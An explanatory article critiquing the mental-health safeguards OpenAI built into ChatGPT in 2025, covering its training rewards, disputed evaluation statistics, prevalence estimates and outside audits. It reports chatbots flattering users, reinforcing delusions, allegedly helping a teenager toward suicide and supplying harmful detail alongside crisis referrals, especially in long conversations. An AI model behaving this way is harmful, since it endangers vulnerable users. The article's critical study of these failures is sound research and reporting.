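# Criticism of the ChatGPT mental-health safeguards developed under Andrea Vallone at OpenAI

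## What did Vallone's team build, and what did OpenAI say it achieved?

A small share of people who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are suicidal, psychotic, manic, or so attached to it that the rest of their life suffers. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to these users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published on 27 October 2025, estimates how common such conversations are and how much the model improved. Clinicians, researchers, journalists and a former OpenAI safety lead have criticised the work. They object that OpenAI evaluated its own results, that the safeguards may fail in long conversations, that the company was planning looser rules for adults at the same time, and that better replies cannot fix the product's design.

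Andrea Vallone led the research behind these replies. She spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. WIRED reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year, and Gizmodo relayed the news in *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. She joined Anthropic, a rival, in January 2026. Field (2026), in The Verge's *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, quotes Vallone as saying that she spent her last year at OpenAI on "a question with almost no established precedents". The question was how a model should respond to signs that a user relies on it too much, or to early signs of mental distress.

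"Model policy" means both the written rules for how a model should respond in a given kind of situation and the team that wrote those rules and turned them into training and tests. It is hard to establish how much of the October update was Vallone's own work. OpenAI's posts about it list only the company as author. Paoli (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, headed the wider mental-health initiative. Most critics address OpenAI rather than Vallone, and their objections to product design or to the company's choice of statistics may concern decisions she did not make.

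### The events before the update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the fault to several changes that had each looked harmless. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

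Before release, the updated model did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed or simulated conversations outside the live product, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company then admitted that none of its release tests had tracked sycophancy. It also admitted that its existing research on emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, was not yet part of the release process.

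Something similar happened with break reminders, a smaller measure. In March 2025 researchers published a study, done by an MIT lab with OpenAI, that had troubling findings about heavy users. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it also conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

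On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. O'Brien and Ortutay's *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (2025) reported their allegations that over months and thousands of exchanges ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts, offered to draft a suicide note and gave him detailed information about a method. OpenAI denied in court that November that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This reply does not settle the allegation, because a chatbot can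 repeatedly direct a user to help and still give dangerous answers between those referrals.

OpenAI described a failure of roughly this kind on the day of the lawsuit, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also announced an update to GPT-5 for forms of distress other than acute self-harm. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT at the time might treat this as playful and explore the idea with curiosity. After the update, it was supposed to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day programme with parental controls, more clinical advisers and a new way of handling acute distress.

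The Raine lawsuit and the cases around it probably hastened OpenAI's work on safeguards and made it more public, but they did not start it. Gizmodo credited the lawsuit with finally pushing the company into public action, although OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic model and introduced break reminders before the suit. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had meant to share its plans after the next major update, but that recent cases had made it speak sooner.

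### From a written policy to a model's behaviour

OpenAI described its method in October as five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. The method centers on what the company calls taxonomies, detailed guides that each list the signs of one kind of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses. The taxonomy for emotional reliance has to distinguish someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT from someone who has given up on other people. The one for mental health covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signals such as an isolated delusion. It leaves out severe depression because OpenAI thought its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

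The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranks above the taxonomies. OpenAI revised it for this update to make more explicit that a model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may stem from distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to this work, drawn from OpenAI's pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, analysed and rated responses from various models, and gave general advice. In one sample conversation that OpenAI published, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers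 a grounding exercise, and suggests contacting a professional, a trusted friend or the US crisis line 988. The model has to avoid endorsing the delusion without dismissing the user, and a simple refusal would achieve neither.

Training then has two stages, as OpenAI had explained in May after the sycophancy episode. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI therefore has to turn a policy into a score at some point, and two papers Vallone co-authored show how it has done this.

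The older one is by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had noticed that people rating responses about self-harm, when left without precise instructions, favoured replies with an American hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Their remedy was to break the policy into small statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A second language model, the automated grader, reads each response and estimates the probability that each statement holds. The total reward is then

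total reward = ordinary helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is mostly one of those probabilities and each w is a weight. An algorithm sets the weights so that ideal responses score above flawed ones, and flawed ones above unacceptable ones. For a request for self-harm methods, the ideal was an empathetic apology that acknowledged the user's emotional state and still declined to give the information. The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the grader's instructions. When human evaluators compared the finished models, 97% of this model's responses were free of disallowed content and it answered 97% of harmless prompts. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 85%, so it was safer but refused far too much.

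Mu and colleagues took the policy as given and did not address how to write a good one. That matters for the later criticism because this kind of reward trains a model to follow whatever rules go into it. A model trained on a clinically poor rule would follow it very consistently.

OpenAI changed how it calculated the reward for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores a response's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A warm and fluent reply that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, while a perfectly safe reply with *h* = 0.2 gets only 0.2. Helpfulness includes how well a response serves the user's underlying well-being, so the model can still receive a high reward when it declines the literal request and offers something better. This seems well suited to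 conversations with people in distress, but the paper contains no direct evidence that it is. Its roughly 9,000 test prompts dealt with crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data. In its October posts, OpenAI did not publish the reward it used for that month's update and wrote only that it had trained the model further.

OpenAI also used automated graders to test models after training. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to that model's safety document, reports a metric called not_unsafe, the share of responses that the grader judges to be free of content that OpenAI's policy disallows. The October update added test sets for emotional reliance and for psychosis, mania and delusions, and OpenAI committed to including both subjects in its standard safety testing of future models. This partly closed the gap it had admitted in May.

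In the last step, OpenAI searches real conversations in the live product for the signs listed in the taxonomies, to estimate how common each kind of distress is and how often the model responds badly. Conversations with these signs are so rare that a search wide enough to find most of them also picks up many false alarms. OpenAI uses what it learns to update the taxonomies, then repeats the process.

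### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI also built measures into the product around the model, the most important of which is routing. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through the context before it answers. In September OpenAI announced that when its systems detected signs of acute distress, the router would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The company argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better, though routing helps only if the systems detect the distress. By late October OpenAI reported that it was re-routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

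The break reminders are simpler. During a long session, users see a small window with a message that they have been chatting for a while and a question about whether it is a good time for a break. They can continue the chat with one click.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory elsewhere. Outside the model, OpenAI planned to add one-click access to emergency services, and it reported in October that it had expanded access to crisis hotlines. Separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, also block some responses that go against the model's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the classifiers had failed to block some content because they rated it as less severe than it was.

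### The claims of 27 October 2025

OpenAI's main claim was that it had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The table gives the figures behind this claim for each of the three areas. The comparisons use different baselines. OpenAI compared the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5 on production traffic and in automated tests, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

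| Claim by OpenAI | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |
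| Automated compliance score, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The user figure for suicide covers people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT has so many users that even small percentages represent large numbers of people. Gizmodo put the number who talk to it about suicide at more than a million a week. The three groups overlap, so adding up the top row would count some users twice.

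The automated scores come from more than 1,000 conversations in each area, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw bad responses. The August model's 27% score for psychosis and mania is therefore not its success rate in real conversations. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the 65% fall in bad responses in production traffic to both additional safeguards and the improved model, and it claimed over 95% reliability on a separate set of long conversations.

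## How much do OpenAI's own figures show?

The automated scores, the clinicians' ratings and the estimates from production traffic (real conversations in the live product) all improved, but by very different amounts. The automated scores for psychosis and mania imply that the August version of GPT-5 failed in 73% of conversations and the October version in 8%, a fall of 89%. Clinicians found a fall of 39% in the same area, and OpenAI estimated 65% for production traffic. For emotional reliance, the automated scores imply a fall of 94%, compared with 42% from the clinicians and about 80% in production. The figures for suicide and self-harm are much closer together, at 61% from the automated scores, 52% from the clinicians and 65% in production.

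Different baselines do not explain the gap. Only the clinicians used the older GPT-4o as their baseline. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking from its release in August, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. An improvement over GPT-4o should therefore look larger than one over the August GPT-5, but the clinicians' figures are smaller in every area.

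The choice of test conversations probably matters more. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. A test made this way can favour a newer model that is no better overall. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's mistakes, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's case was less extreme, since the August model scored 27% and the October model was an update of it with many of the same weaknesses. Selection probably still explains some of the rise from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI published nothing that would show how much. The August model already scored 77% on the suicide test, so selection could not inflate the gain as much there. The three measures also nearly agree in that area.

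OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the model on it, and used an automated grader to score the replies against it. A high compliance rate is good evidence that the training worked, but it can't show that the policy was right. City AM's *ChatGPT* raised this objection, arguing that internal definitions of "desirable behaviour" and controlled tests could make the results look better than they would in everyday use. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives a concrete example. OpenAI had published a model reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over people. The reply encourages human contact, then asks what makes conversations with the chatbot feel easier or better. Casey Newton, who wrote the column and discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, doubted that anyone trying to reduce another person's dependence would start by asking for a compliment.

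OpenAI asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, so the policy reflects more than the company's own opinion. But OpenAI recruited those clinicians from its own network and did not say whether the ones who wrote ideal responses also rated the models.

### How far the clinicians' ratings help

The clinicians' ratings are the best check in the October post because they do not depend on the automated grader. Their main weakness is that OpenAI published only relative reductions in undesired responses. A 39% reduction could mean a drop from 50% of responses to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%. Platformer read the ratings as a sign that OpenAI still had more work to do, and a 39% reduction does leave 61% of the undesired responses.

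The samples were also fairly small. If each model wrote half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania, and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in undesired responses would be roughly 23% to 51%. OpenAI did not report a confidence interval or say whether the raters knew which model had written each response.

The clinicians often disagreed with each other. OpenAI reported that they reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time. That sounds respectable, but two people who rated at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

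κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The middle of OpenAI's range is 74%, which makes pₒ 0.74. If each clinician calls half of the responses bad, pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If each calls only a fifth of them bad, pₑ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19. The same 74% can therefore mean moderate agreement or not much more than chance.

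OpenAI called the reliability "fair" and published no kappa. On one widely used scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, though OpenAI may have meant the word loosely. Other evaluators publish both raw agreement and kappa. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared an automated judge with the majority view of human experts and reported 83.3% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.667.

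Random rating errors make a real improvement look smaller, so disagreement between raters does not only count against OpenAI. Two clinicians who each misjudged about 15% of responses at random would agree 74% of the time. Suppose the true failure rate fell by 89%, as in the automated test. If it started at 73%, clinicians with that error rate would still have seen a fall of about 68%. If it started at 20%, they would have seen a fall of only about 42%, close to the 39% they reported. The clinicians' figure is therefore compatible with a much larger real improvement, provided GPT-4o's failure rate on their conversations was fairly low. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the failure rates behind the percentages.

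### The scores changed within weeks

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* on 12 November 2025, sixteen days after the October figures. It covers the next two models and gives new scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. All scores below use the not_unsafe metric.

| Test | August GPT-5, October report | October GPT-5, October report | August GPT-5, November report | October GPT-5, November report | GPT-5.1 Instant, November report |
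|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |

The August model's score on emotional reliance rose by 18 points between the two reports, which cut the October update's apparent gain from 47 points to 30. The gain on self-harm intent disappeared, with both versions scoring 0.893 in the second report. The gain on self-harm instructions was 8.5 points in both reports, and the gain on mental health, the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, was slightly larger in the second.

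OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests might evolve and, in the accompanying post, that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. But it did not explain these particular changes in the November card. On a test of about 1,000 conversations, chance would rarely move a score by more than about four points, so the 18-point shift probably came from a different set of conversations or a different grader. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't tell whether 0.507 or 0.688 better describes the August model.

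GPT-5.1 Instant then did worse than the October model in two of the areas that the October update had targeted. OpenAI described both declines as slight, but the failure rate doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI had used relative changes for its headline claim of a 65% to 80% improvement, so it is fair to measure a setback the same way. GPT-5.1 Instant still scored far above the August model on both tests.

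The November card also includes early measurements of live use from A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave different models to different groups of users. GPT-5.1 Instant showed a slight improvement over the October model on mental health, a possible decline on emotional reliance, and no change on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had low confidence in all three results because bad replies are rare and the tests were small. It had high confidence that GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model of the pair, handled emotional reliance better in live use than its predecessor. But the model's score on the offline test of emotional reliance had dropped from 0.812 to 0.785.

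The company's explanation is that offline tests approximate the worst case. They typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, and the new model has to recover. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that a 92% compliance rate does not measure how often the model replies well in ordinary use, and that an offline score can move in the opposite direction from live performance.

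OpenAI had named GPT-5-thinking as a possible destination for users in acute distress, but the model scored only 0.466 on the card's mental health test. It failed in more than half of the conversations, over nine times as often as the October default model. It did better than the October model on the two self-harm tests, scoring 0.959 for intent and 0.979 for instructions. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5-thinking would therefore have been a sensible choice for suicidal users but a poor one for delusional users, and OpenAI had good reason to prefer the October model for psychosis and mania. GPT-5-thinking may still have been among the "safer models" used for routing by late October, since OpenAI did not name them.

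### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's prevalence estimates drew more attention than its test scores. Platformer applied them to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and calculated that 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million had conversations that suggested suicidal planning or intent, and another 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI's percentages are uncertain.

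OpenAI needs an automated detector to find rare conversations among billions of messages. Two numbers describe how well a detector works: precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of real cases it flags. OpenAI acknowledged that it accepts some false alarms to improve recall, but published neither number.

A hypothetical example shows why a detector's error rates matter. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 80% sensitivity finds 560 of them. If it also has 99.9% specificity, it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. In total it flags about 1,559 people, or 0.156% of users. That is more than double the true rate, and only 36% of the flags are correct.

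False alarms alone would flag 0.1% of users in this example, but OpenAI reported 0.07%, so its real detector must be better than this one, or the company must have corrected the raw count in a way it did not describe. Even with a better detector, the true prevalence could fall within a wide range. Suppose 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged. If the detector catches 80% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the true prevalence is about 0.025%. If it catches 40% and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the true prevalence is about 0.15%. The reported figure could therefore be too high or too low, and OpenAI itself warned that its estimates "may change materially".

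Several mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. As quoted by Slashdot, they thought that those most at risk from a chatbot's constant validation included people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. That estimate and OpenAI's 0.07% can both be right, because OpenAI counted people whose messages showed signs of an emergency in a given week, and most people prone to delusions will not show such signs in most weeks. The professionals' objection is strongest against Altman's statement that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", because a small weekly count of emergencies does not show that few users are vulnerable.

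The weekly window makes other comparisons difficult too. Platformer set the estimates beside a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers thoughts over a whole year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent that people typed into ChatGPT in one week. Comparing the two can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less distressed than other people.

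Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, objected that the company had given no earlier rates. In his New York Times essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that the missing comparisons "would show whether things have actually improved". His objection holds for prevalence but less so for the model's replies, which OpenAI did compare with those of earlier models. Adler proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, noting that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety problems. He conceded that those reports are imperfect but thought they let the public follow progress. Reports from OpenAI would help only if the company used the same detector each time or also applied each new detector to old conversations.

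Even a long series of such reports would not show whether ChatGPT causes distress. People already in crisis may turn to a chatbot, a chatbot may make a crisis worse, and both can be true of the same person. City AM and Platformer each raised this question in October 2025. Newton hoped OpenAI would publish data within six months or a year on whether its changes had made these harms less common. A fall would be encouraging, but it could also come from a change in who uses ChatGPT. A/B tests would give better evidence. OpenAI already uses them to compare models' replies and could also use them to compare how often each model's users later show signs of distress.

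It is unclear whether OpenAI has updated its October 2025 prevalence estimates. Its user base has grown to more than 900 million a week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published that September. If those rates still held, a billion weekly users would include about 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders gained some new data in August 2026, when the research organisation Transluce released a privacy-preserving dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and with Anthropic's Claude.

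### Published caveats and an open benchmark

In OpenAI's defense, critics found most of these weaknesses in its own documents. It stated which model served as the baseline, warned that its test conversations were unusually hard, reported the clinicians' disagreement, and disclosed the decline in GPT-5.1 Instant's scores. But the subtitle of the October post made the 65% to 80% claim without any of the caveats. Readers also need failure rates, kappa, precision and recall to judge how uncertain the figures are, and a warning does not replace them.

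MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released on 23 September 2026, is a more substantial answer. It is a public set of test conversations with criteria for scoring the replies, and more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argued that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark also covers everyday matters such as stress, a difficult relationship, or supporting someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short machine-written item, reports 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, 5,262 weighted criteria, and experts in 22 countries. OpenAI has since included sections on the benchmark in its safety reports *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October.

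Making the criteria public partly answers the objection that OpenAI grades its own work, because anyone can now read them, dispute them, and score the models with a different grader. Researchers had already done this with HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians selected 610 conversations that bear on mental health, and a panel of three language models from different vendors graded the replies of 20 AI models. The subset was needed because a strong overall HealthBench score can make a model look competent in psychiatry even though nobody has measured that separately.

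Public tests have their own weakness, since developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. MentalHealthBench also uses synthetic conversations, so it can't measure how many ChatGPT users are in distress or whether a good reply helps them. A high score for a 2026 model doesn't help to decide between the 39% and the 89% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania in 2025. That would require running GPT-4o and both the August and October versions of GPT-5 on the same conversations, and having clinicians rate the replies without knowing which model produced them.

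## Do the safeguards hold in outside tests and in long conversations?

Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond much better than GPT-4o to users who are openly in crisis. Indirect requests, delusions and long conversations still cause failures. Few of the tests can isolate the effect of the October 2025 update, because most compare models released many months apart.

The first tests were small. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that the newer model gave harmful answers more often. OpenAI replied that the comparison did not reflect that month's update, which is a good defense of the updated model but not of the August version of GPT-5. Later that month the Guardian tried a few prompts on the updated model, and some replies combined crisis resources with practical details a suicidal user might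 be looking for.

Clinicians then found serious failures when they role-played patients with the free version of ChatGPT-5. King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK ran the test with the Guardian, and Macao News (2025) reported that they based some of the characters on case studies used in training. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients with conditions that included psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder and suicidal thoughts, according to iAfrica. ChatGPT went along with one character's claim to be "the next Einstein". It also congratulated a character who thought himself invincible on his "god-mode energy", according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). OpenAI had used almost the same example in August to show what an upcoming update would fix.

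The reports appeared about two months after that update. Two clinicians role-playing a handful of characters can show that a bad failure is easy to find, but they can't estimate how often it happens. The role-plays also can't show whether the update helped, because that would require having the same conversations with an older model.

### Simulated patients

Automated simulations cover many more cases. One language model writes the messages of a distressed user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model grades the replies.

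*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 2,160 scenarios based on 18 documented cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios by varying the cases for users of different ages, genders and incomes. They covered addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and the user's messages in each followed a clinical model of how the condition progresses, from early warning signs to acute crisis. The study's grader judged that 37% of the chatbots' replies made further harm more likely and 53% made it less likely.

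GPT-5 did best of the four models, but the competition was weak. The other three, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale, are all models that anyone can download, so the 37% is not a failure rate for ChatGPT. The grader was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that may favor the kind of reply GPT-5 gives. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave it the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so that it would judge each reply independently. As a result, it could easily miss a reply that was dangerous only because of something the user had written several messages before.

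A second audit used simulated users who reacted to the chatbot and tried to provoke a failure. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, with six user goals, such as getting validation or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). GPT-5 averaged 3.02, the second-best result, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

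Claude models played both the user and the judge in the main run, which could have favoured Claude. With GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still the lowest. One of the lead researchers works at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft has its own chatbot. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but they did not agree closely, and the clinicians in OpenAI's own evaluation had also often disagreed.

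Weilnhammer and colleagues found the highest risk where normally supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. Warm encouragement, for example, may help someone with depression but make someone with mania worse. This is a difficulty for any written policy, because the right response depends on the user's condition, which is often unclear.

### Open crises and indirect requests

Transluce published the largest independent evaluation on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 model variants, released by eight developers between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were written as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half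 are more exploratory, and it is less clear how a good chatbot should handle them.

The newer models did much better in obvious crises. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5).

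If OpenAI's newest models fall within the first range, they reinforced delusions at least 48% less often than GPT-4o (from 69% to 36%) and perhaps as much as 98% less often (from 82% to 2%). Even 48% is a larger reduction than the 39% that OpenAI's clinicians found for psychosis and mania in October 2025, though the tests differ and the newer models include most of another year's work. The evaluation is good evidence that ChatGPT improved after GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from the update that Vallone's team worked on.

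The remaining failures tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still produced creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user. Some still helped write farewell notes to loved ones. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

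Models also increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful material anyway. Axios noted that this was an improvement on older systems, which more often produced the harmful content with no sign of concern. But a test that only checks for a hotline number will pass some bad replies. The Guardian's prompts had drawn similar mixed replies in October 2025, so the problem persisted for at least ten months after the update.

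Creative writing is hard to set a policy for. Many people write about suicide without being suicidal, including novelists and the bereaved, and a model that refused them all would fail many users to protect a few. Transluce called this a grey area. It seems reasonable to hold a model to a higher standard when the conversation already contains signs of distress, which most of the models missed.

Hotline referrals are also still unreliable. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, ran its own test, DistressBench, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In about 35% of conversations, the models recognised the distress but did not refer the user to any crisis resource, according to Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*. The headline wrongly presents this as a share of chatbots rather than of conversations.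 The models did worst in conversations with several turns, where they tended to offer empathy instead of a referral. This is consistent with Transluce's finding, since referrals can become more common and still be missing in a third of cases. The figure also pools three companies' models, so ChatGPT's own rate may be quite different.

Transluce depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some of its access, which gave it some reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, and Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. All three companies also gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from their APIs, the interfaces through which developers use a model directly. Transluce published the transcripts, the judges' results and a template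 of the legal agreements, so others can check whether it was too lenient. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way.

Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. This matters because OpenAI's defence rests partly on safeguards outside the model, and its system cards report tests done without them. The result covers several companies, and Transluce could test GPT-4o and its contemporaries only through the API, because the apps no longer offered them. Still, it gives little support to the idea that routing and classifiers catch most of the model's mistakes.

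*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit using 56 conversations of 20 turns each, also found large differences between the API and the chat interface. The two results are compatible, since the chat interface can behave differently from the API without being safer overall. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but it still reinforced them substantially.

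### Why long conversations are harder

A chatbot produces each reply by reading the conversation so far and predicting a fitting continuation, so earlier messages can weaken the effect of its safety training. If the model has already agreed with a delusion ten times, agreeing again fits the pattern. A practical question can look innocent when the user's alarming remark is hundreds of messages back or in a different chat.

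This probably explains much of what OpenAI admitted in August 2025, when it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It described a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

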